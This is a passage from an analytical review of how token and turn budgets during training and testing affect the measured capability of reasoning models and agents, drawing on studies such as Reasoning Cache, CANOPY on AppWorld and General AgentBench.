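A success rate does not distinguish between failures with different causes. Two agents could each solve 40 of 100 tasks, but one might submit 55 wrong answers and run out of turns 5 times, while the other submits 10 wrong answers and runs out 50 times. More turns might let the second agent solve many of the tasks it failed, but would do little for the first, which usually submits an answer with turns left.

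An evaluator should record whether each run ended in submission, truncation, crash or handoff, and its final turn and token counts. A crash is a software or machine failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions that broken infrastructure often forces restarts. Longer runs have more time to crash, so counting crashes as the agent's failures makes large budgets look worse than they are. Rerunning crashed attempts can introduce the opposite bias if shorter runs that happen to finish replace long ones. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single model call exceeded 90 minutes.

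In a handoff, the agent stops and returns the task to a person, for example because it lacks a password. This may be the right decision, but most benchmarks don't score it separately. To judge its timing, evaluators also need to record the turn by which the agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck.

The timing of submissions can also help show why an agent stopped. In a comparison of agent harnesses, METR (2026) noted that an agent with too few tokens might "panic" and submit many of its solutions right at the end. A cluster of submissions just before the limit suggests that the agent is reacting to the budget, while wrong submissions spread over the first third of the budget suggest that it stopped for some other reason.

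### Capability scores and token budgets

Official capability evaluations also depend on the test budget. Many report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) gives 80% time horizons for a suite of short cybersecurity tasks at two token budgets.

| Token budget per task | Frontier at the time | One recent frontier model |
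|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 2 hours | about 40 minutes |
| 50 million | about 14 hours | about 4 hours |

A twentyfold increase in the token budget multiplied the estimated frontier time horizon by about seven. For models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter. A reported two-hour horizon is therefore incomplete without the token budget used to measure it.

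Whether an agent solves a particular task can also depend on its budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI cautions that results from METR suggest such gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

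McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain from a larger token budget differed greatly between fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although the gain varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Part of this difference is because the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro was already much larger.

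Raising the budget can also make a test too easy to be useful. METR quotes AISI as saying that success rates were too high to calculate time horizons without the cap of 2.5 million tokens. METR has a similar problem with its own tasks and labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR gives each run a token limit and a time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

AISI varied only the test budget, so its results don't show how any model's training limit affected its score. It also based its estimates for smaller budgets on longer runs, counting a success as a failure if it came after the smaller budget would have run out. The two-hour figure therefore describes agents interrupted at 2.5 million tokens, and agents that knew they had only that many might have finished more tasks.

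## Reasoning for longer than training allowed

A budget mismatch is easiest to study in a model that works on one problem without tools. The budget is then the number of tokens the model may write, and slow commands or long tool outputs can't end the attempt early. Most such experiments use competition mathematics, because a program can check the final answer.

### The formal question

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, describe the mismatch with two token limits, $H_{\text{train}}$ for training and $H_{\text{test}}$ for testing. A model $\pi$ receives a problem $x$ with correct answer $y$ and writes a text $z$ that ends in an answer. The reward $r(y,z)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Average performance under a limit $H$ is

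$$\text{Perf}(\pi,H)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y,z)\big]\quad\text{subject to } |z|\le H .$$

Reinforcement learning maximizes this quantity on the training problems with $H=H_{\text{train}}$. Users care about its value on new problems with $H=H_{\text{test}}$, which may be many times larger than $H_{\text{train}}$. The model extrapolates if $\text{Perf}(\pi,H_{\text{test}})$ is higher than $\text{Perf}(\pi,H_{\text{train}})$ on those new problems.

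Wu and colleagues say that maximizing performance under the training limit does not also maximize it under a much larger test limit, for two reasons. First, only attempts that finish within $H_{\text{train}}$ tokens can earn a reward, so training implicitly penalizes longer ones. The model learns to finish by about that point even when it has more room, which leaves the extra budget unused. Second, if a model trained with a 16,000-token limit does reach token 40,000, it has to continue from far more of its own reasoning than it ever had in training. The result is often repetitive, which can waste the extra budget.

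Setting the training budget $H_{\text{train}}$ equal to the test budget $H_{\text{test}}$ would remove the mismatch, but the compute needed for training rises steeply with reasoning length, and a harder problem may need an even larger budget.

Testing either reason requires knowing the training limit, which developers often don't publish. Wu and colleagues estimate it from where a model stops. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has a context window of 262,144 tokens but finished 99% of its attempts at one competition within 16K, so they infer a training limit of about 16K. The estimate is plausible, but because it is based on where the model stopped, it can't also be evidence that the limit caused the stopping.

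### Three training budgets compared

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on easy mathematics problems with token limits of 4K, 8K and 16K. They tested each version with up to 32K tokens.

The model trained at 4K was the best of the three when tested at 4K, but it gained nothing between 8K and 32K. It had become more likely to stop early with a wrong answer. The model trained at 8K made the best use of longer budgets. On AIME 2025, it kept improving up to 24K, three times its training budget, and then its gains flattened. When tested at 16K, the model trained at 16K did worse than the one trained at 8K.

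Setlur and colleagues varied the training budget, so the difference between the 4K and 8K models is direct evidence that a low limit can teach a model to stop too soon. They attribute the weak 16K result to noisier updates on long attempts. Matching the training budget to the deployment budget therefore isn't always best. However, their listed settings for 8K and 16K training also differ in batch size and number of attempts per problem, so the budget may not explain the whole gap between the 8K and 16K results.

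The penalty on wrong answers can lengthen responses even when training limits their length. When a model gives a wrong answer within the limit, the update lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the one that ends it. Some of that probability moves to continuing, for example by checking the result again. To test this, Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from wrong responses, and responses stopped growing in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained with those updates did better, and doubling the test budget widened its lead. Under a 4K limit, though, many attempts with extra checks run over and also score 0, which pushes the model back toward short answers.

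Extra checks and guesses are of little use unless the model can recognize a correct answer. Suppose each guess fails with probability $p$ and the model always recognizes a correct answer. After $k$ independent guesses, it fails with probability $p^k$. With $p=0.8$, it succeeds 36% of the time with two guesses and 83% of the time with eight.

Setlur and colleagues compared two tasks that differ in how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. In the game Countdown, checking an equation is much easier than finding one, and models trained with 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times their training budget. Checking a five-digit multiplication is about as hard as doing it, and a model trained on this task gained at most two percentage points from 16 times as many tokens. It improved much beyond its training budget only if the researchers had first fine-tuned it on solutions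 that check their intermediate steps. A model that stops improving with more tokens may therefore lack a reliable way to use them, whatever its training limit was.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. With 8K tokens, a model trained only on easy problems scored 54.3% on a test of mixed difficulty, compared with 58.9% for one trained on all difficulties. With 32K tokens on AIME 2025, the model trained only on easy problems did better. Setlur and colleagues explain that hard problems often need more than 8K tokens, so training on them at that limit penalizes long attempts and produces overly short solutions.

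Their final model trained on easy problems with an 8K-token limit, then on harder ones with a 16K limit. It scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 35.5% for the original model, and its accuracy kept improving up to 32K tokens, twice its longest training limit. They say repetition is the main obstacle to going further, because beyond a certain length the model tends to copy earlier parts of its reasoning. This fits the account of unfamiliar text. But they attribute the repetition to the original model, so their training limit may have had little to do with it.

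### Supervised models flatten too

Setlur and colleagues also ran ten openly available reasoning models on AIME 2025 with about 32K tokens each. Most improved up to about 16K and gained little after that. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to imitate solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1, extrapolated about as well as the models trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation doesn't penalize long attempts, which suggests that such penalties are not the main cause of the plateau.

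Setlur and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek-R1 solutions varied enough in length to keep the model from learning a typical stopping point. Another imitation-trained model, MiniMath-R1-1.5B, barely benefited from longer outputs, and they suspect this is because it learned from smaller problems. Both explanations are guesses, since the models differ in many ways besides the length of their training examples. The model that Teknium and colleagues fine-tuned also produced reasoning much longer than its training examples.

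The way the survey created smaller budgets also limits the conclusions it supports. Setlur and colleagues generated each response once with the full budget, then cut it off at 8K or 16K. If most responses had already ended by 16K, accuracy couldn't rise much after that. The curve alone doesn't show why they ended there, so the experiment with 4K, 8K and 16K training is much stronger evidence about the effect of the training limit.

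### Varying only the training budget

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find polynomial roots, using limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested it on new polynomial problems (in-distribution, because they resemble the training problems) and on arithmetic expressions with mixed operations (out-of-distribution).

They first tested each model with the same token limit it had in training, so the training and test limits changed together. They then tested every model with 4,096 tokens, which compares the models down one column of the grid in the previous section. Because the models also started from the same weights and learned from the same problems, a consistent difference between them in the second test must come from the training limit.

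Both tests showed the same pattern. Accuracy on polynomials stopped improving beyond a training limit of 256 tokens and fell slightly, while accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as the limit increased to 4,096. A developer who checked only polynomials would have concluded that 256 tokens was enough.

Training under the limits of 128 and 256 tokens seems to have gone wrong because the models learned to answer with little reasoning. In the training records, their average reward stayed near zero at first and began to rise just as their responses suddenly became much shorter. Under the 4,096-token limit, responses grew longer throughout training.

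In one published example, the problem is to find the smallest root of $5x^3+13x^2+4x-4=0$, write it as a fraction $n/m$, and give $|n|\cdot|m|$. The roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, so the answer is 2. The model trained at 128 tokens wrote only the answer. The one trained at 256 listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2 and chose −2 as the smallest, so it reached 2 despite two wrong roots and a wrong comparison. The model trained at 4,096 tested candidates one by one and wrongly rejected −1, but then factored the polynomial and found all three roots. All three models get full reward for this problem, but only the last used a method that would work on many other problems.

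Xue and colleagues use a toy model to explain how this could happen. The model combines a shortcut that memorizes answers to the training inputs with a general rule that works on any input. One step of reasoning can multiply a number by at most 1.1, but the correct answer requires multiplying by 2. Eight steps are enough, since $1.1^8\approx 2.14$. The shortcut keeps the error on training inputs below 0.006 with any number of steps. On other inputs, the error is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more. The result depends on training penalizing memorization more than the general rule, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts may escape such a penalty.

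Xue and colleagues ran a small experiment, training the model three times at each limit and testing it on 100 problems of each kind. Their main results count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct, though single attempts show the same overall pattern. The design isolates an effect of the training limit on how well the model's reasoning transfers, but because the test limit stayed fixed, it doesn't show how much each model would gain from more tokens.

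### Splitting a long budget into short rounds

Reasoning Cache, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, avoids long continuous texts altogether. It uses the same model in a loop of four steps:

1. **Reason.** The model works on the problem for up to 16K tokens.
2. **Summarize.** It condenses this reasoning, along with any earlier summary, into one or two paragraphs.
3. **Discard.** The loop deletes the full reasoning.
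4. **Continue.** The model receives the original problem and the new summary, and starts reasoning again.

If $z_R^{(t)}$ is the reasoning in round $t$ and $z_S^{(t)}$ is the summary after it, the loop alternates between

$$z_R^{(t)}\sim\pi\big(\cdot\mid x,\,z_S^{(t-1)}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad z_S^{(t)}\sim\pi\big(\cdot\mid x,\,z_R^{(t)},\,z_S^{(t-1)}\big),$$

with a separate instruction for each task. The answer from the last round counts. Twelve rounds of 16K tokens make a budget of 192K. Summaries can add up to about 25,000 tokens, which Wu and colleagues leave out of the count.

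A model that reaches an answer after 12K tokens would ordinarily stop there, whether its limit was 16K or 192K. The loop instead has it summarize the attempt and begin another round. This addresses early stopping and keeps each round within a length the model was trained on, but it changes the task from writing one long text to writing several linked short ones. A good score at 192K therefore shows that the model can use a large budget over twelve rounds, but not that it could write one useful text of that length.

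Models are often better at solving a problem from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch, and the loop relies on this. Wu and colleagues used a second language model to classify what the first did after each summary. The first model most often checked the earlier result. In many cases it tried a different approach, and sometimes it repeated the same approach without checking it. It rarely ignored the summary.

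They then trained the model for this kind of work. For each problem, they ran three rounds, picked two of the resulting summaries, and had the model make eight attempts from each. They rewarded each attempt only for its own answer. In a later stage, they stored summaries and used them as starting points for further rounds, so the model could practice on summaries from long chains without generating each chain from the beginning. The reported training budget of 16K tokens is therefore the limit on a single attempt. Three rounds contain up to 48K tokens of reasoning, and the stored summaries came from even longer chains.

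### What the loop contributes and what training adds

In the headline result, accuracy on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition held after the base model's release, rises from 40% to nearly 70% with about half a million tokens. The 40% matches the untrained model's score with ordinary decoding at 16K tokens, so the gain combines the effects of the loop, the training and the larger budget. In the more detailed results, which help separate these effects, the loop had 192K tokens on the two mathematics competitions and 256K on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

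| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary decoding at 16K | 46.0 | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, with the loop | 59.4 | 56.7 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning at 32K, with the loop | 66.0 | 60.2 | 33.5 |
| Trained for the loop, with the loop | 74.9 | 66.3 | 34.1 |

On HMMT, most of the improvement comes from the loop alone, which adds 16.9 points to the untrained model. Training for the loop adds another 9.6. On AIME, training adds slightly more than the loop, 15.5 points compared with 13.4.

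Any reinforcement learning on these problems would have produced some of the training gain. Training for the loop adds 8.9 points over ordinary training on AIME and 6.1 on HMMT, but only 0.6 on FrontierScience. The evidence that loop training teaches something distinctive is therefore good for mathematics and weak for science. The comparison is also imperfect because ordinary training allowed 32K tokens per attempt instead of 16K.

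Training improved the model's use of additional rounds as well as its first answer. When both models used the loop, the trained model's lead over the untrained one grew with the budget. On AIME, the training stage with stored summaries added 2.7 points at 16K and 9.4 points at 192K. When Wu and colleagues repeated that stage without the stored summaries, the gain at 192K was only about 4 points. Much of the improvement in late rounds seems to come from practice on late summaries.

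Spending the tokens in other ways helped less. Appending "Wait, let me continue thinking" whenever the model finished, which overrides its decision to stop, raised the untrained model's HMMT score from 39.8% to 46.7% but lowered its FrontierScience score from 23.3% to 20.1%. The model rarely changed its answer after the first few continuations and later became repetitive. Early stopping therefore can't be the only obstacle, although text that resumes after a final answer is unusual. Passing the full previous attempt to the next round and telling the model to refine it gave 50.0% on HMMT. On IMO-AnswerBench, another set of olympiad problems, taking the most common answer from sixteen separate 16K attempts also scored lower than one 256K run of the loop.

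The gains extend to problems that the untrained model otherwise seems unable to solve. Wu and colleagues selected problems that this model had failed to solve in all 256 ordinary attempts. With the loop and 256K tokens, the untrained model solved 20% of them in at least one of sixteen runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

### What summarizing can lose

A summary helps only if it keeps the information needed for the next round. Wu and colleagues found that summaries containing only the answer worked poorly, while those of two or more paragraphs worked best. Keeping everything worked worse than summarizing, perhaps because irrelevant steps make the useful ones harder to find and the input becomes longer than the inputs the model was trained on.

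They expect the method to do worst on problems that require searching many possibilities. One HMMT problem asks for the smallest sum of distinct squares whose digits include each of 1 to 9 exactly once. A summary from the untrained model gives 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as the only valid combination found after trying many others. In the next round, the model can easily check that these squares qualify. To show that no smaller sum works, it would also need a list of the combinations already ruled out, which could soon outgrow a few paragraphs. Without that list, the model may repeat the same search or rely on an incomplete one.

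Very short rounds cause a similar loss. When Wu and colleagues reduced each round from 16K to 8K tokens, accuracy hardly changed. At 4K, nearly half of the rounds ended before the model reached an answer, and accuracy fell substantially. The summaries then recorded so little progress that the model tended to start over.

Some models are also worse at writing or using summaries. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which specializes in long reasoning, sometimes left out important details or ignored the summary, and gained less from the loop. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to write better summaries by rewarding each one according to how often the next attempts succeeded, but a model trained only this way was no better than the original. They suggest that the reward was misleading, because even an excellent summary gets no reward if the problem is too hard to finish in one more round.

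The reward for reasoning also gives the model no incentive to spend an early round gathering information that would help in later ones, because each attempt earns credit only for its own answer. This does little harm if every round brings the solution closer, but it may discourage the exploration that the hardest problems require.

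## Taking more turns than training allowed

An agent gets a reply from its environment after every turn, unlike a model reasoning on its own. An error message or a page of documentation can contain facts that more reasoning would not have produced, so an agent might keep improving where a pure reasoning model levels off. But each reply takes up context, and an agent with extra turns can break something that already worked.

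### Twice the training budget on AppWorld

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld and then doubled its turn limit. AppWorld is a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps with 457 functions between them. On each turn, the agent writes Python code, and the environment runs it and returns the output. A task counts as solved only if the final state of the apps passes every unit test.

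The agent was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and its training rollouts were limited to 50 turns and 32K tokens. Pu and colleagues chose these limits to cover the successful attempts on hard tasks in a pilot run with the untrained model. They also kept the hardest tasks in training, although some earlier work had dropped such tasks as harmful. To get a usable signal from them, they had the agent attempt each task 32 times per update. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 81% for a group of 32. They call the full recipe CANOPY.

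They then tested the same weights with 100 turns and 61K tokens. The normal test has 168 tasks, and the challenge test has 417, including some that use apps absent from training. The scores below are success rates in percent, averaged over four runs. The last column gives the gain as a share of the tasks that failed under the smaller budget.

| Model and test | 50 turns, 32K | 100 turns, 61K | Gain | Share of failures removed |
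|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, normal | 22.8 | 32.4 | +9.6 | 12% |
| Trained, normal | 79.5 | 83.2 | +3.7 | 18% |
| Trained, challenge | 54.6 | 66.1 | +11.5 | 25% |

On the normal test, the untrained model gained more points from the larger budget than the trained one did, so a model can benefit from extra turns without CANOPY's training. But the trained model had fewer failures left to fix, and it fixed a larger share of them. Most of the overall improvement still came from training, since the untrained model with 100 turns was 47 points behind the trained model with 50.

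The trained model improved mainly on the hardest tasks and on unfamiliar apps, while its scores on easy tasks were already close to the maximum. The larger budget also let the agent solve new tasks, rather than only making it more reliable on tasks it could already solve. On the challenge test, the share of tasks solved in at least one of four runs rose from 67.7% to 82.5%.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in software repair, with several settings changed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with up to 80 turns and 36K tokens, on repositories that don't appear in the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, training raised average success from 31.3% to 47.9%, and a larger turn and context budget added another 2.3 points. During training, a run scored −0.2 if it produced no patch and 0 if its patch was wrong. This scoring favors submitting something before the limit, which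 may have left the agent with less use for extra turns, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### What else changed with the budget

Because Pu and colleagues raised the turn and context limits together, it's unclear from their results how much each contributed. The turn limit was probably the tighter of the two. In their training logs, the average rollout had 42.5 turns under a cap of 50, which means that at least half of the rollouts lasted more than 35 turns. The token limit stopped only 0.18% of training rollouts. The average rollout used about 11,000 tokens, or roughly 260 per turn. At that rate, 100 turns would take about 26,000 tokens, which still fits within the original 32K.

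However, these are averages over training tasks, and rollouts got shorter as training went on. A task in an unfamiliar app may require the agent to read much more documentation per turn.

The sampling temperature also changed, from 0.9 in the 50-turn test, the same as in training, to 0.6 in the 100-turn test. A lower temperature makes a model choose improbable tokens less often, which could by itself prevent some errors over a long run. The longer context also required YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model represents positions in the text so that it can handle longer inputs. These changes could explain part of the gain, and part of the untrained model's gain too if its settings changed in the same way.

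Rerunning the 50-turn test with the new sampling settings would help separate the causes. It would be even simpler to count the successes in the 100-turn test that came after turn 50. The extra turns can't have helped a budget-blind agent that had already finished by then. Pu and colleagues report neither comparison. They estimate that the randomness of test runs adds an error of about half a point to a four-run average on the normal test, so the 3.7-point gain is unlikely to be chance.

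The experiment used a single training budget, so it also covers only one row of the grid described earlier. An agent trained with 100 turns might have scored higher or lower than 83.2% on the normal test. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalizing truncated attempts always leaves an agent unable to use a larger budget. CANOPY's training gave a reward of 0 to an agent that looped until it hit the turn limit, as it did for any other failure.

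How often the limit stops a run may matter more than the penalty. *LexiHorizon* compared search agents trained with 64K and 128K tokens of context and otherwise identical settings. At 64K, the limit kept cutting runs off, and then response length and tool use fell sharply. At 128K, responses stayed long, and tool use rose gradually before leveling off. An agent that has mostly stopped searching during training is unlikely to make much use of a larger budget later.

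### Searching an image for longer

Mini-o3, the image-searching agent from Lai and colleagues, was trained with at most six turns, and its training masked attempts that exceeded that limit. According to *LogT* (2026), which used it as a baseline, the agent is built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its only tool is zooming in. Long runs carry unusually little risk in this task because a badly chosen zoom wastes a turn but can't damage the image, whereas a bad edit to a program can leave it worse than before.

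Liang and colleagues report Mini-o3's accuracy with limits of 4 and 32 turns on VisualProbe, a benchmark for finding small details in large images. They also report results for their own agent, which they trained to answer with whatever it has found when its turns run out.

| VisualProbe accuracy (%) | Mini-o3, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | Liang's agent, 4 turns | Liang's agent, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
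| Easy | 42.4 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 66.7 |
| Medium | 36.7 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 51.0 |
| Hard | 26.5 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 48.1 |

Mini-o3's gains of 14 to 25 points overstate how well it extrapolates beyond its training limit. They are measured from a four-turn limit, and training allowed six turns, so some of the improvement comes from turns five and six. Mini-o3 also gives no answer when the limit stops it in the middle of a search. Liang and colleagues' agent, which does answer when stopped, gained only 5.5 points on the easy questions and 9.1 on the hard ones from the same 28 extra turns. Much of Mini-o3's improvement therefore seems to come from having enough turns to reach an answer.

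The number of turns each correct answer took is better evidence. In the test by Lai and colleagues, 14.2% of correct answers took eight turns or more, which is beyond the training limit. If the same share applies to Mini-o3's 48.0% accuracy on the hard questions with 32 turns, these longer answers account for about seven points of that accuracy. This estimate is rough because it combines two evaluations, but it is close to what Liang and colleagues' agent gained on the same questions.

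This is cleaner evidence of extrapolation than the AppWorld result, because a correct answer on turn ten can't be due to a change in temperature between two tests.

### Making agents continue

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They combined 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks into General AgentBench, which covers search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Every agent can call the tools from all the benchmarks, so it has to work out which are relevant. They evaluated ten models from 2025 on it, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested five of them under increasing context budgets.

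Whenever one of their agents tried to finish before reaching the budget, the harness replaced its final action with an instruction to continue. The agents started each task from scratch under each budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then leveled off or fell, but in some cases it fluctuated or fell from the start.

To locate the leveling-off point, Li and colleagues compared the same tasks under neighboring budgets. Let $\bar d^{(k)}$ be the average change in accuracy from budget $k$ to the next larger one. They calculated a lower confidence bound on that change,

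$$C_k=\bar d^{(k)}-z_{1-\alpha}\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated sampling error, $z_{1-\alpha}$ sets the confidence level (95% here), and the square root corrects for testing $n$ of the benchmark's $N$ tasks. The plateau is the budget reached by the last increase for which $C_k$ is above zero.

Li and colleagues worked through the calculation for Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, on 189 search tasks with budgets of 64K, 80K, 96K, 112K and 128K tokens. The first three increases gave statistically significant gains, each with a smaller margin than the last. For the step from 112K to 128K, the lower bound was −0.045, so they placed the plateau at 112K. The negative bound means only that one attempt at each task couldn't confirm a further gain, so accuracy may still have been rising.

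Individual tasks often switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li and colleagues suggest that a long history interferes with the agent's reasoning and makes it lose correct answers it found earlier. They also point out that two fresh runs of the same agent can differ by chance. Both probably contribute, but forcing the agent to continue makes the first problem worse. Under the largest budget, an agent that has the right answer after 40K tokens must use another 88K, during which its score on that task can fall but not rise.

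Two more elaborate ways of continuing didn't remove the plateau. In one, the agent summarized its progress before each turn. In the other, GPT-5 checked the agent's work, and the agent revised its approach in response. GPT-5's feedback raised scores, especially in coding, but accuracy still leveled off or fell. Li and colleagues conclude that the plateau is an inherent limit of longer runs.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Both alternatives still required the agent to fill the budget, and Li and colleagues tested them on only two models in two of the four areas. They also excluded methods that keep the context short by discarding old material, because these don't enlarge the context.

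Pu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that more turns do little for untrained general agents, yet their own untrained model gained 9.6 points. The two findings are compatible because Pu and colleagues let the agent finish when it chose to, so a larger limit affected only the runs that needed it. The budgets are also hard to compare, since the search test for Qwen3-235B started at 64K tokens, slightly above the largest budget on AppWorld. The published results don't show how the plateaus relate to the budgets these models had in training, so a plateau at 112K could be well below or well above the training limit.

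Using the compute to make four separate attempts rather than one raised by about half the chance that at least one was correct, but the agents often failed to pick the correct one.

### Longer tasks and larger actions

An agent may also face tasks that need more steps than any it trained on, whatever its turn limit. Kim and colleagues call success on such tasks horizon generalization. They found it in models trained with a reduced horizon, for example by using macro actions, which combine several steps into one turn. They tested the models on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

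In Sudoku, the number of empty cells sets the length of the task. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the work, reports 20 to 30 empty cells in training and 45 in the longest test it mentions, or 1.5 to 2.25 times as many. *horizon length*, labindex's summary, lists Qwen3-1.7B as the main model.

Some arithmetic shows why training on shorter puzzles can help with longer ones. If an agent fills each cell correctly with probability $p$ and can't undo a mistake, it completes a puzzle with $H$ empty cells with probability $p^H$.

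| Accuracy per cell | 25 empty cells | 45 empty cells |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 47% | 25% |
| 99% | 78% | 64% |

Raising accuracy per cell by two percentage points multiplies the success rate by about 1.7 on the shorter puzzle and 2.5 on the longer one. If shorter episodes make training stable enough to gain those two points, the benefit is greatest on puzzles longer than any in training. WisPaper attributes the result to this kind of gain in accuracy per step. It also notes that the agents had trouble with puzzles that required a solving technique they hadn't learned, so the longer puzzles had to be solvable with techniques they already knew.

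Macro actions also change how many turns a task takes. In the Sudoku environment of *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), the agent fills one cell per turn, so a puzzle with 45 empty cells requires at least 45 turns. An agent that filled three cells per turn would need only 15, fewer than a one-cell agent needs for a puzzle with 25 empty cells. Horizon generalization to puzzles with more empty cells therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent took more turns than in training, so it is only indirect evidence about larger turn budgets.

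The idea predates its use for language models. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) trained agents to reach goals up to 10 meters away and tested them on goals up to 50 meters away. The most successful approach generalized well to the longer distances, and adding a planner to break up the route didn't improve its results. Distance matters little if the best first step toward a far goal is the same as the best first step toward a point along the way. Filling in a Sudoku cell can have this property, but debugging often doesn't, because the right next step may depend on the results of everything tried so far.

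*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* provides a counterexample. After fine-tuning on four-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B completed every four-step task but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Mistakes accumulated, but the model was also unreliable on individual steps after the fourth. When the researchers supplied a correct history, so that no earlier mistake could interfere, its accuracy on those steps was still only 68.8% in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-step tasks. Four perfect steps followed by four at 68.8% would give a success rate of about 22%, close to the 25% observed.

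### When extra turns help

Extra turns can only help on tasks that the agent could solve but hasn't yet. The AppWorld results fit this, since the gains came on hard tasks and in new apps. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) varied the turn limit during training for web agents and found that longer limits helped on content-management tasks that require exploration but made little difference on simpler Reddit tasks.

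*UltraHorizon* (2025) let agents experiment as often as they liked to discover the hidden rules of a grid world, but their performance still dropped sharply as the number of rules rose from one to five. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of sustaining reasoning and memory over a long run, though several rules acting at once may also be harder to tell apart.

Error recovery is another plausible difference, because an agent that has never had to repair a failed attempt may not use 50 more turns well. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* comes closest to testing this. It fine-tuned command-line agents on examples capped at different lengths, from 4K to 16K tokens. The 4K agent gave up too easily, while the 16K agent was the most persistent in trying to recover on tasks where it had to react to unexpected results. The same persistence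 hurt its performance on tasks that agents trained on shorter examples already solved.

Pu and colleagues designed their training to preserve long rollouts in which the agent recovers from errors. They put no separate cap on how much the agent writes in each turn, and they give every token equal weight, so that a long rollout counts for more than a short one. Without the equal weighting, the agent scored 5.4 points lower on the normal test. But they ran this comparison with 50 turns, so it doesn't show whether the weighting helped the agent use 100.

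Extra turns may help more when each one brings new information. This could explain why an agent keeps benefiting from a file search but not from a fifth look at the same proof, but the idea remains mostly untested. A proper test would give one agent the same number of extra turns with informative and uninformative replies. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who added GPT-5 feedback to make the replies more useful. Scores rose but still plateaued.

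Researchers have studied context length more, and their results are harder to reconcile. In mathematics, Wu and colleagues got continued gains by deleting old reasoning after each summary. The summaries that Li and colleagues tried on General AgentBench didn't prevent a plateau, possibly because their agents still had to fill an ever larger context.

The contents of the context also matter. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) identifies self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, as a major cause of failure in agents, though it notes that fine-tuning might change this. Self-conditioning can't explain the fine-tuned Qwen model's poor accuracy after step four, because the history in that experiment was correct. However, later steps had both a higher step number and more accumulated material, and either could have lowered accuracy. Testing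 an agent that takes more turns while its context stays the same size would help separate the two.

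## Stopping early with budget left

An agent can fail by ending its run with most of its budget left. Quitting is premature if further work would probably have improved the result. An agent that fixes a bug in 12 turns of a 150-turn budget has no reason to continue, and one that needs a password should stop and ask for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5のプロンプティング*, the Japanese edition of its guide to a 2026 model, suggests telling the agent to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide.

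### Telling premature quitting from sensible stopping

An evaluator can test directly whether an agent stopped too early by continuing the run. Suppose an agent stops with budget left on 50 tasks, and 20 of its results are correct. The evaluator restores each run to the point where it stopped and has the agent carry on. Twelve of the 30 wrong results become right, and three of the 20 right ones become wrong. The agent gains nine correct results, so on average it was stopping too early, although stopping was the better choice in three of the runs.

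The test is imperfect because an agent sent back to work by a harness message may infer that its answer was wrong. The extra work also uses tokens, and fresh attempts with the same number of tokens might have gained more than nine tasks.

### Agents that finish hours early

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, gave agents a task on which stopping early rarely makes sense. The agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch without looking at the original code, work that would take an expert at least several days. Agents had up to 12 hours for each of the 20 papers. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements and gives partial credit.

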